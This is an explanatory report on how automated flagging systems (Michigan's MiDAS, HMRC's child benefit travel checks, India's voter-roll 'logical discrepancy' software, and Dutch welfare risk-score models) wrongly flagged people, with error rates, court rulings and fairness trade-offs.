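The best-known figure for MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from an early review of 22,427 of the 53,633 fraud cases that the system flagged between October 2013 and August 2015. Reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of the reviewed cases, according to *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). The review did not use a random sample, so the rate may not hold for the cases not yet reviewed.

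A larger review that ended in August 2017 covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000, or 70%, and said it was refunding US$20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

The reversal rate was much lower when a person had been involved. In 22,589 of the cases, the computer had started the process and then referred the case to an investigator. The State of Michigan reported that it reversed 44% of these, or about 9,900. That leaves roughly 34,000 reversals among the other 40,195 cases, a rate of about 85%. Investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so their involvement may not explain the whole gap. Even with investigators involved, the process was an unreliable way to identify fraud, since officials later reversed 44% of the findings.

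Some claimants whose fraud determinations were reversed had still owed money. In most of the reversed cases, the state said, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the agency discovered that claimants had not earned the wages in a quarterly report during the weeks of their claim. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), found no overpayment in 5% of the reversals.

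By the state's own account, MiDAS was much better at finding overpayments than fraud. A discrepancy may show that someone received too much money, but not whether they lied. An honest claimant who was overpaid US$2,000 might have had to repay it, but should not have faced a penalty several times as large.

By May 2017, the agency owed refunds in only 13% of the reversed cases. In the rest, it often had not yet collected any of the penalty. Some people who were owed nothing had still spent months or years with a fraud finding against them.

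Claimants whose wages or tax refunds the state had taken sued in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit for suing began when the state took their property, not when it issued the fraud notice. This helped people who first learned of the accusation when the state took their money. In 2022 the court allowed the claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process under Michigan's constitution, and the state settled for US$20 million later that year.

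*Cahoo* was a federal case against agency officials and companies that had worked on MiDAS. In 2019 the appeals court let the claims against the officials continue because the claimants had plausibly alleged that the agency took their property without adequate notice or a chance to respond. The court did not decide whether the officials were liable.

### When a missing return flight became evidence of emigration

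In August 2025, the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began stopping child benefit for families who appeared to have left the country. One recipient, Simon Pilbrow, had taken his wife and two children to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying out of Heathrow and back. Two years later, HMRC wrote to him that it had no record of his return and had stopped his payments, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*.

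Parents generally have to live in the UK to claim child benefit, but after a baby's birth HMRC may have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16. A family that emigrates without telling HMRC could therefore keep being paid for years. HMRC estimated that it lost £270 million to error and fraud in child benefit in 2024–25, or 2% of spending, and unreported moves abroad were among the most common causes. Officials thought it better to investigate suspicious cases than to make all 6.9 million families reconfirm their eligibility.

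HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which compared them with passenger information that airlines submit before a flight. If the records showed a departure and no return for at least 12 weeks, the Home Office reported a match. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains why a return could be missing. Passenger information records who intends to travel, so it can include someone who cancels shortly before departure. The UK does not collect border control data when people leave, and its data on arrivals were not on the system that the Home Office used for sharing data. The search covered only flights, so it missed the return of anyone who flew out and came home by ferry or train.

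Sharna Vincent's family booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but could not go because of a serious illness, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. HMRC wrote to her two years later. People in Northern Ireland were especially likely to have incomplete records, because they could fly out from Belfast, return through Dublin and cross the land border without a passenger record.

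HMRC knew that the travel data could not establish where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, it searched a random sample of 200,000 claimants and first excluded people whose tax records showed they still worked in the UK. It then suspended payments to 3,656 people and found 61% of them ineligible. At least 1.1% of the sample had been claiming wrongly, which made this a much more promising search than one for noncitizens on a voter roll. But the pilot stopped payments to 1,411 people who were entitled to them.

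HMRC then made the process worse in several ways before expanding it. It dropped the initial check of tax records because the experienced staff it had planned to use were unavailable and managers thought the check was too complicated for temporary workers. For travel to most European countries, it sent people a 73-question form that it had not tested. The search also began to cover five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after it had begun sending the letters. With a one-year search, neither Pilbrow's holiday nor Vincent's cancelled trip would have led to a letter in 2025.

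The check that HMRC dropped used the pay and tax records that it receives from employers as the tax authority. These records do not cover self-employed people and are not conclusive in every case, but steady wages from a UK employer are good evidence that somebody has not emigrated.

Claimants instead had a month to send return tickets, three months of bank statements, a letter from a child's school and a medical summary from their doctor. A family that had never travelled could not supply return tickets. HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible people, whom it expected to make up less than 1% of all recipients.

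### How many families were eligible

By October 2025, HMRC had opened 23,794 child benefit enquiries and suspended payment in every one. John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that about 14,400 families had proved eligible and 9,300 ineligible by 27 July 2026 (Marks, 2026). About 61% of the flags in closed cases were therefore wrong. HMRC had initially said it was confident that most of the suspensions were correct, according to Revenuebenefits' *HMRC child benefit checks*.

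HMRC's prediction about the number of people affected was still correct. The 14,400 eligible families were only about 0.2% of all child benefit recipients. As with SAVE, they were a small share of the whole population but a large share of the people flagged.

Of the 826 families flagged in Northern Ireland, 744 were eligible, so 90% of the flags were wrong, compared with about 60% elsewhere. HMRC could have foreseen much of this difference, because officials had already documented the gaps in data on travel between the UK and Ireland.

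The totals are less certain than they look, because much of the evidence that families were ineligible was that they had not replied to HMRC. HMRC had classed only about 1,000 families as ineligible by the end of December, but 9,600 by the end of February. Between those dates, Marks said that people in 5,600 open cases had not answered HMRC's letters or calls and were deemed to have left the country, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*.

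A family's failure to reply is probably stronger evidence that the flag was right than a Texas voter's is. A family still in Britain would notice the missing money, £44.95 a week for two children at 2026–27 rates, and have a strong reason to call, whereas a family in Spain might never see the letter. But some people who had seemed ineligible later showed that they were eligible, and the total fell by about 300 between March and July.

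Some of the 14,400, however, may not have been entitled to the benefit. After complaints mounted in October, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents, and the National Audit Office thought this had probably lowered the standard of evidence.

### What HMRC changed

HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October 2025 and ran a simplified version of the tax-record check on those it had already opened. This cleared 5,327 families by mid-November, and their payments resumed automatically, with arrears. They had gone without the money for weeks because HMRC checked its own files only after suspending their payments.

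The tax-record check would not have prevented most of the errors. If HMRC had removed those 5,327 families at the start, about 9,000 eligible families would still have lost their payments, and roughly half of the remaining flags would have been wrong. To protect those families, HMRC also had to change what happened while it was investigating.

HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026. Families now have at least a month to respond before HMRC suspends anything, and a further month afterwards to send evidence. They no longer need letters from schools or doctors. HMRC checks tax records first. The travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC also excludes people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases in which the child was born after the parent's apparent absence.

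By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650 of them, finding nearly half of the families in the closed cases ineligible. That share may rise as HMRC closes the cases of people who do not reply, as it did in the first round. Still, the new process has already flagged several hundred eligible families. Those who replied in time kept their payments while they proved they were eligible.

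The first round saved an estimated £60 million, less than half of what HMRC had expected for the year, and led to more than 22,500 telephone calls from claimants. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC cited this as a sign that the effect on claimants had been limited. However, compensation required evidence of financial loss or distress, so the figure would not include families who were just relieved to have their money back.

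Marks now expects the programme to save less than the £350 million that the government forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering a longer search period, with safeguards to avoid flagging absences that ended before the family claimed child benefit and to avoid investigating the same person twice. With a longer period, HMRC would find more families who emigrated years ago, but it would also flag more people for old holidays, and they are less likely to have kept their tickets as evidence.

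## Flags from family records on India's voter rolls

India's election authorities can flag a voter because of a parent's or grandparent's entry on a voter roll more than 20 years old, whereas the UK's travel checks concerned a claimant's own journeys.

The Election Commission of India, the independent body that runs national and state elections, announced a Special Intensive Revision (SIR) of the voter rolls in June 2025. Unlike an ordinary update, in which officials add and remove individual names, an intensive revision requires every voter to return a form to stay on the roll. The revision began in Bihar, and that October the Commission extended it to 12 more states and territories, including West Bengal, which would elect a new state assembly in April 2026.

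After the revision in Bihar, the Election Commission introduced "mapping" to reduce the paperwork. Voters who could find themselves or a relative on the roll from the last intensive revision (2002 in West Bengal) did not have to show documents. "Unmapped" voters, who could find no such link, had to prove they were eligible. According to The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, Chief Election Commissioner Gyanesh Kumar said that "the burden of proof was shifting from the citizens to the database".

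A few weeks before the draft rolls were due, the Election Commission switched on software that checked each link to the old roll and flagged those that looked implausible. The Commission calls these flags "logical discrepancies". By mid-December the software had flagged 13.1 million people in West Bengal, or 17% of the state's voters, and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh, or 41%.

### How an honest family breaks the rules

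Gopal and Malati Datta, an invented couple born in 1940 and 1965, are on West Bengal's 2002 roll. Their eight children, born between 1985 and 1998, were too young to vote in 2002, so each now has to link to a parent's entry on that roll. The table shows how the rules that The Reporters' Collective found in the software apply to this family, all of whom have filled in their forms truthfully.

| What the software flags | How the Dattas trigger it |
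|---|---|
| The relative's name differs from the old roll | The 2002 roll spells the surname Dutta |
| More than six voters link to one person | Seven of the children link to Gopal |
| A parent is less than 15 years older | Anita, the eldest, links to Malati, who was 37 in 2002. A computer misread the old page as 27, which makes her ten years older than Anita |
| A parent is more than 45 years older | Gopal was 58 when his youngest son was born |
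| A grandparent is less than 40 years older | Anita's daughter, born in 2004, links to Malati, who is 39 years older |
| The voter's sex does not fit the name | One son is called Suman, a man's name in Bengal but often a woman's elsewhere in India |

Official versions of the rules vary. An order in the Supreme Court of India's *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India & Ors* (2026) puts the upper limit for a parent at 50 years. In the southern state of Karnataka, officials also flag siblings born less than nine months apart and cases where one parent has six or more children, according to The News Minute's *Karnataka SIR*. Another list of triggers, in a News Minute explainer, includes women listed under a husband's name now and a father's name on the old roll. Many women who married between the two revisions fit that description.

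Some of these rules give much stronger evidence of a problem than others. ThePrint reported that the Commission found people with more than 100 supposed children, which cannot be accurate family records. Nagaland Tribune's *Bengal SIR* (2026) reports that election officials in West Bengal also cited cases in which they believed fake voters had invented relatives to stay on the roll.

A limit of six children also flags real families. The Commission defended the limit by citing a 2019–21 survey in which the average Indian household had 4.4 members. It took this to mean two or three children. But household size counts only people who currently live together. Gopal's children were born decades ago, when families were larger, and most of them would have left home.

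Spelling differences are the weakest ground for suspicion, but they produced the most flags. In January, officials broke down 9.1 million flagged cases in West Bengal by type, according to the Free Press Journal's *Election Commission Of India Gives Breakup Of 91.46 Lakh 'Logical Discrepancy' Cases* (a lakh is 100,000). About 5.1 million were name mismatches, 2.4 million involved six or more voters linked to one father, and 475,000 involved a father no more than 15 years older than his child.

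Bengali surnames often have several English forms. Krishnan reports in *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?* that Kalyan Banerjee, a lawyer and member of parliament, told the Supreme Court his son was under suspicion because of the names Banerjee and Bandopadhyay, two forms of the same surname. A clerk who knows Bengali could clear such a case by comparing the two entries, much as a clerk in Georgia could have spotted a missing hyphen.

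The errors also affect some people more than others. The Wire found that mismatches in fathers' names were concentrated in areas such as the hill districts around Darjeeling and Kalimpong, where naming customs differ. It pointed out that West Bengal has one of India's highest rates of child marriage, so some mothers may really be less than 15 years older than their children. When the Commission's age rules came before the Supreme Court, Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether India was a country "where there is no child marriage".

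Nobody knows how many flags came from misread pages like Malati's. A senior election official told The Reporters' Collective that the Commission had not tested its digital copies of the old rolls, and that they might be 95% accurate in one state and 60% in another. The Commission had reason to be cautious, because it had dropped software for finding duplicate voters in Bihar and told the Supreme Court that many of the suspected duplicates were not duplicates.

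### From notice to hearing

About 14 million people in West Bengal had received notices to prove their eligibility to vote by 19 January 2026, according to a Supreme Court order of that day. The order put the number of logical discrepancies at 13.6 million. Officials in the state gave figures of 9.1 to 9.5 million that month, and it is unclear why the counts differ so much.

The order made it easier to respond. Officials had to display the names of flagged voters at village council, block and city ward offices, and people who had not yet replied got ten more days from the date of display. Suman could hand in documents near home or send a representative, such as a political party's local agent. When he handed in his documents, he was entitled to a hearing and a receipt. To prove his date of birth, he could use the admission card for his school examinations at about age 16, along with the pass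 certificate.

Suman might still not know why the software had flagged him. Shyam Divan, a lawyer for West Bengal, told the court in February that although it had ordered the Commission to disclose its reasons, the public lists had only cryptic codes in the reasons column. Bagchi replied that the Commission had told the court the reasons were on its website. Divan said that about 7 million of the flags, roughly half, were due to minor spelling differences, and asked the court to withdraw those notices.

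Chief Justice Surya Kant thought that impractical. He said that "bona fide persons cannot be left out" because of such mistakes, and suggested that the state lend the Commission officers who knew Bengali, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *West Bengal SIR*. Someone who could read Bengali would then handle the case, but Suman would still have to attend.

Suman also could not find out what evidence would be enough. District officials had asked the Commission for written guidance on resolving logical discrepancies but had received none when The Reporters' Collective published its investigation. Suman's school certificate would confirm his age and name his father as Gopal Datta, but it would not show that this was the same man as the Gopal Dutta on the 2002 roll, which was the only point in doubt.

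Sahidullah Munshi, a former judge of the Calcutta High Court, submitted his documents twice, including his passport, but officials still marked him "not found". He did not mention his old job because he wanted to be treated like everyone else. Officials restored his name after the case became public.

### Adjudication at four minutes a case

By February the process had stalled. The Commission and the state government were in open conflict over the revision and disagreed about whether the state had supplied officers senior enough to decide the claims. On 20 February the Supreme Court of India used its special constitutional powers to assign the undecided cases to serving and retired judges.

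The Commission published the final roll eight days later with 6,006,675 people marked "under adjudication". The Wire (2026) reported that their names were on the roll but they could not vote unless a judge cleared them. Flagged voters in West Bengal therefore lost the vote while officials were still deciding, whereas a flagged voter in Texas could generally vote until a registrar cancelled the registration.

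About 732 judicial officers took on the work, according to IANS's *Bengal phase 2 polls*. They gave up their leave, worked on Sundays and finished in the first week of April. Each officer averaged about 8,200 cases in six weeks, or 195 a day without a day off. An officer who worked 12 hours a day would have had less than four minutes for each voter.

| West Bengal voters | Number |
|---|---|
| Left off the draft roll before any hearings | 5.82 million |
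| Sent to judicial officers | 6.01 million |
| Kept on the roll by judicial officers | 3.27 million |
| Removed by judicial officers | 2.72 million |
| Decided but awaiting an electronic signature | 22,163 |
| Removed in the whole revision | 9.08 million |

ThePrint and the Deccan Chronicle's *Only 1,468 Voters’ Names Restored Before Last Phase of WB Polls* reported the Election Commission data behind the outcomes in the table. The people with logical discrepancies are separate from those left off the draft roll, whose removal officials generally attributed to death, absence or duplication.

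At most about a quarter of the 13.1 million flags in December can have been right. Subtracting the 5.82 million early exclusions from the total leaves about 3.3 million people removed later. Even if the software had flagged all of them and every removal was correct, the remaining three-quarters of the flags were on people who stayed on the roll.

The Commission emphasises a different ratio. *Can't Interfere with Poll Results* (Roy, 2026) reports that the Commission's lawyers told the Supreme Court that judicial officers had rejected 47% of the cases they decided, though the published figures give 45%. This is some evidence that the revision found real problems, since a judge without a stake in the dispute had looked at each case. But the judges saw only the cases left after officials had cleared millions of easier ones, and a rejection shows only that the voter's papers did not persuade a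 judge who had a few minutes to read them. Some of the people rejected were probably ineligible, and others must have lacked the right document.

### Appeals too late for the vote

Careful appeals would show which removals were mistakes. In March the Supreme Court of India created tribunals of retired judges to hear appeals, and the Commission set up 19 of them. Voters could file online or at a local magistrate's office. Some complained that they were not told why they had been excluded, which makes an appeal hard to write. In April the Court said they could raise this with the tribunals, and asked the tribunals to examine the full records and give people the reasons.

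The tribunals were ready to start work on 13 April, ten days before the first phase of voting. By then people had filed over 3.4 million appeals, some of them against voters the judges had kept on the rolls. To finish by 27 April, the cutoff for the second phase, each tribunal would have had to decide about 12,000 cases a day.

The excluded voters asked to vote while their appeals were pending, and on 13 April the Supreme Court of India refused. It reasoned that a voter's earlier place on the roll had created a presumption that the entry was correct, but that the judicial officers' check "displaces the presumption of correctness". It added that if a pending appeal could allow an excluded person to vote, an objector's pending appeal could also prevent someone a judicial officer had cleared from voting.

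The court could have avoided that problem by letting both groups vote until the tribunals ruled, as Texas does when a voter requests a hearing after a cancellation. Some people whom a judge had just found ineligible would then have voted. How serious that is depends on how reliable the findings were, and at four minutes a case the court had little basis for treating them as nearly final. Making people wait for a ruling was certain to exclude eligible voters, because someone who wins an appeal in May has still missed an election in April.

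Tribunals restored 136 names before the first phase of voting and 1,468 before the second, out of about 2.7 million that the judges had removed. Election officials did not seem to know how many cases were still pending. Majibar Rahman, a history teacher, was still waiting for a decision when Biswas (2026) interviewed him the day before the second phase for *Only 1,468 voters restored for Bengal’s final phase rolls*. He couldn't vote, although he was the first polling officer at a station in Ranaghat.

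In April, the Supreme Court said it could not interfere with the results unless a winning margin was smaller than the number of exclusions. In August, according to Jain's *'Can We Direct Fresh Elections?'* (2026), lawyers told the court that exclusions had exceeded the margin in some constituencies, and the judges asked whether they had the power to order fresh elections. Even in those constituencies, nobody can say how the excluded people would have voted, or how many were eligible.

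On 4 June, West Bengal's food department ordered officials to remove people from a subsidised food scheme if the revision had deleted them from the voter roll, according to The Reporters' Collective. A family that could not prove its link to a 2002 voter list might therefore lose its rations as well as its vote.

### An undecided legal question

In May 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the revision of Bihar's voter rolls as a proportionate way to make them accurate. The challengers had cited an older decision, *Lal Babu Hussein*, to argue that people already on the roll should be presumed to be citizens. According to LiveLaw's *'SIR Meets Proportionality Test'*, the court held that this presumption is rebuttable and does not prevent a general check. The judgment, as quoted by The Wire, still requires officials examining someone's citizenship to act with "due regard to the presumption operating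 in favour of an elector".

Bihar's revision had not originally included logical discrepancies, so the ruling did not settle whether those flags were lawful. The question came up again when the Commission began revising Delhi's roll. *Delhi SIR* (Jain, 2026) reported that petitioners there said nobody had defined the category and officials were issuing notices arbitrarily. In September the court expressed concern about notices being issued mechanically and suggested that the Commission publish answers to frequently asked questions.

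On 28 October the Commission's lawyer argued that the court had examined and upheld every step of the revision. Bagchi disagreed, saying the court had permitted the category in West Bengal as an interim arrangement and "We have not finally adjudicated upon the legality of the logical discrepancy exercise" (Roy, in *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR*). The judges also asked how someone who was personally on the 2003 voter list could be a logical discrepancy. They urged the Commission to contact voters missing from the draft roll, according to the Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court questions Election Commission on use of Form 6* (2026).

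These were oral remarks, and Bagchi warned against treating them as conclusive. If the court eventually finds the category unlawful, the ruling will come after an election in which a voter could be kept from voting because of a logical discrepancy.

### Assam's register and the burden of proof

Assam, in north-eastern India, had already used family records to decide who was a citizen. Its National Register of Citizens, which officials updated between 2015 and 2019, was meant to list every citizen living in the state. Residents had to apply and show that they, or an ancestor, had been there before 25 March 1971.

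Applicants who relied on an ancestor cited the ancestor's entry in an old record and submitted a family tree. A computer assembled a second tree from all the applications that named the same ancestor, and officials compared the two to catch strangers who had falsely claimed a real family's ancestor. The six-child rule addresses the same concern. If Suman had listed seven siblings and a brother had forgotten one, the mismatch could have led to a hearing for the family. The final list left out about 1.9 million of 33 million applicants.

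People who fail to establish their citizenship in Assam may have to go before a Foreigners Tribunal. Section 9 of the Foreigners Act of 1946 put the burden of persuasion on the person whose status was in question, who had to prove they were not a foreigner. The Immigration and Foreigners Act of 2025 has replaced the 1946 law, but the burden still falls on the individual, according to The Wire.

The usual justification is that people know more than the state about their own birth and parents. They often do, but someone born at home in a village may know exactly where and when they were born and still have no birth certificate.

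One advantage of an explicit burden, for the person who bears it, is that courts can decide when it begins. In *Rahim Ali*, a 2024 case from Assam, the Supreme Court held that the authorities could not rely on section 9 until they had some material basis for suspecting a person and had shared it with that person. The court also treated small differences in names and dates across Rahim Ali's documents as ordinary errors.

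No statute puts a comparable burden on a voter with a logical discrepancy, and enrolment creates a presumption in the voter's favour. The Commission has claimed the power to demand documents from people who say they are citizens by birth, according to The Reporters' Collective. But much of the burden in West Bengal came from the procedure. The software flagged Suman, he received a notice to bring documents, officials had no written standard for judging them, and he could not vote until a judge was satisfied. Each step might look routine, but together they required him to prove his eligibility or lose his vote.

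This kind of burden is harder for voters to challenge because they must first persuade a court that it exists. The Commission could remove it more easily, though, since much of the change would not need new legislation. It could require an officer to compare the two spellings before sending a notice, or let flagged voters keep voting until someone decides against them.

Someone removed from the roll can face both kinds of burden. Under the Bihar judgment, officials can refer doubts about a removed voter's citizenship to the authorities who decide such cases. The court said removal from the roll does not itself affect a claim to citizenship. But a voter who could not satisfy an election officer may then have to prove their citizenship under the 2025 Act, possibly with the same documents.

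## Flags from machine-learned risk scores in welfare

The software in West Bengal applied rules, so flagged voters could in principle find out which rule their family had broken. A risk score may not be based on any such rule. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learned model to score each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients between 0 and 1, and investigated those with the highest scores.

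Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, spent two years obtaining the model, its source code and the data behind it.

### How Rotterdam built its score

1. The city gathered old cases whose outcome it knew. It had files on 12,707 people it had already investigated, and about half of them had the label "yes fraud". The label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating.
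2. It chose the features, which are the facts about each person that the model may use. There were 315, including age, sex, neighbourhood, ability to speak Dutch and dozens of caseworkers' personal assessments.
3. A program looked for combinations of features that separated the two labels, a process called training. It built 500 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, and each new tree corrected some of the errors of the trees before it.
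4. The city ran the finished model on everyone receiving welfare and ranked them by score.
5. It set a cut-off. People in the top 10% were liable to investigation, and on average the city selected about 1,000 a year.

The cut-off score for investigation depends partly on how many cases the investigators can handle. If a city hires enough staff to investigate 2,000 people instead of 1,000, the person ranked 1,500th becomes a suspect without having done anything new.

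### Only people under investigation get a label

Suppose that in both the north and the south of a city, 20% of welfare recipients have broken a rule. In the north, investigators pick 1,000 recipients at random and find 200 violations. In the south, they follow up 1,000 tips from neighbours and find 500.

A model trained on these cases will treat living in the south as a sign of risk, although the two areas are the same. The city then sends more investigators to the south, so most of the new labels come from there too. The city learns little about the north because people it doesn't investigate have no label. This is the selective labels problem.

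Rotterdam's training data mixed random checks with anonymous tips and checks on whole categories of people, such as all the men in one postcode. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with around 21% in the city's random sample. The city would not explain in detail how it had selected people, so outsiders cannot tell which groups the selection made look riskier than they were.

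Young people were underrepresented in the data. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the file included only 52 people under 27, when a representative one would have had about 880. Age was nevertheless the most important feature in the model, and being young raised a person's score. With so few examples, a handful of unusual cases could have had a large effect.

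Rotterdam had a partial remedy, since labels from its random checks alone would not have had this problem. But there were far fewer of these labels, and the city pooled them with the rest.

### What a person with a high score can dispute

The WIRED journalists started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed his details one at a time. A higher position on the list means a higher risk score, and anyone above 27,000 could face investigation.

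| Change to the profile | Position on the list |
|---|---|
| Typical man | 16,815 |
| Is a woman | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 23,491 |
| Has come out of a long relationship | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 28,717 |

All of this may be true of a woman who has followed every rule, and she has no document that would disprove her score.

Correcting a mistake in the data might not help her much either. In a decision tree, the answer to one question determines which question comes next, so the same fact can raise one person's score and lower another's. Some of the data also had no clear meaning. About half of the people in the file had the code 0 for their native language, and the city did not know what it stood for. The system recorded a 1 for anything a caseworker wrote in a general comment field, whether praise or criticism.

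People also had trouble finding out that they had anything to dispute. Government-backed auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to another article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

### Whom Rotterdam's model flagged, and how accurately

To test the effect of language, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data that were identical except that everyone spoke Dutch well in one and poorly in the other. The model was 2.2 times as likely to flag people when they spoke Dutch poorly. In the same test for sex, women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men. When the journalists changed several features together, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

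These results show whom the model flagged. The journalists could not work out how often it was wrong about each group, because the city refused to release the outcome of each investigation.

The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called it "essentially random guessing", which may be slightly harsh. If the 50% refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, 1,000 investigations would find about 315 violations instead of 210. The number of people investigated needlessly would fall from 790 to 685, which is still more than two-thirds of those selected.

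Rotterdam changed the model's features four times before suspending it in 2021. The city later agreed that the language features were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, and said that no such model could be entirely free from bias.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find errors in a larger share of the cases it did investigate. The model used only 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. Its design let staff see how each feature affected the score. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

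Officials then tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants, to see which merited investigation. The results below come from Lighthouse Reports' analysis of Smart Check, converted to figures per 1,000 applicants.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
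| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 40% | 33% |

The first three rows suggest bias against people without Dutch nationality. The last row suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

Both can be true because the two groups had different base rates. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others merited investigation. If the city adjusted the model to have a 30% false positive rate and a 50% detection rate for both groups, about 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants would still be wrong, compared with 29% for everyone else. A model that makes mistakes can't equalise all of these measures while the base rates differ.

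The base rates themselves depend on what staff considered worth investigating, and the city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation.

Amsterdam decided to equalise the number of people wrongly flagged per 1,000 in each group (the second row). It reasoned that this number showed how needless investigations were distributed, whereas the share of wrong flags mainly measured efficiency. The choice makes sense for anyone concerned with who bears the burden of those investigations, but it is a value judgement that can't be settled with data.

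In the first version of the model, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western nationality. To reduce this gap, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the opposite for cases that had not merited investigation. This weakened the link in the model between suspicion and features associated with a non-Western nationality. Afterwards the rates of wrongful flagging were nearly equal, but the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, grew.

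### Why Amsterdam stopped

In 2023 the city tried the model for a few months on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding cases that deserved investigation. The bias also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

The city flagged too many people, probably because its cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, though officials could have raised this cut-off.

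The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 98 of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean about 120 women wrongly flagged. Even if the model's underlying error rate were the same for both sexes, a gap at least that large would appear in about one pilot in ten.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but he conceded that the city could not definitely say it was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

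Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers. In the city's tests, they too had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called stopping "a bit like no decision", because the old process had biases of its own. His objection is a good one, but it doesn't show that the city should have continued, because in the pilot Smart Check had much the same bias as the caseworkers and led to more investigations.

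### SyRI and the right to know how a score works

Outsiders can have this argument about Amsterdam because the city published its methods and shared its results. The Dutch national government took the opposite approach with SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined personal data from several agencies to identify people likely to commit benefit or tax fraud.

On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). A government may interfere with that right to prevent fraud, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Proportionality is hard to judge without knowing what the system looks for or how it reaches a result. According to a case summary from the University of Antwerp, the law gave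 welfare recipients too little insight into either.

The government refused to disclose meaningful information about the model, even at the hearing. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the court was not persuaded this secrecy was necessary, and that without the information, people under suspicion could hardly challenge the decision to investigate them.

Agencies have a reason to keep their risk factors secret, since people who know what triggers an investigation may learn to avoid it. That is a serious concern if the trigger is a pattern of bank transfers. It is a much weaker reason for hiding the use of age or sex, which a fraudster cannot easily change.

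The government did not appeal, so the judgment is final, according to Privacy First, a Dutch privacy group. But the court objected to a particular law and its lack of safeguards, not to every use of risk scores. Rotterdam stopped using SyRI in 2019 but kept using its own model for two more years.

Other European welfare agencies have faced similar complaints. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. Campaigners have taken the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against disabled people and people on low incomes. In Sweden, journalists found in 2024 that the social insurance agency's model was more likely to wrongly flag women, people from migrant backgrounds and people on low incomes.

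The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to decide which claims for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to check further. In 2024 it released an internal analysis that found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not yet tested for bias by race or sex. It responded that a member of staff always makes the final decision.

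### Does a score only select cases?

Amsterdam gave a fuller version of the same answer, under which nobody would lose money because of a score alone. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes a procedure in which one employee would check whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide whether to pay the benefit.

Supporters can also argue that an agency has to choose its cases somehow. If Rotterdam picked people at random, about 79 of every 100 would have done nothing wrong. Caseworkers make biased choices too, and few agencies measure this bias. An accurate enough model could spare many innocent people an investigation and catch honest mistakes before they led to large debts.

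An investigation is a burden in itself. In Amsterdam, officials can demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit some of them at home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, and Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, acknowledged that this could mean it had "wrongly harassed people". In Rotterdam, investigators went through one mother's laundry, counted the toothbrushes and asked her intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint.

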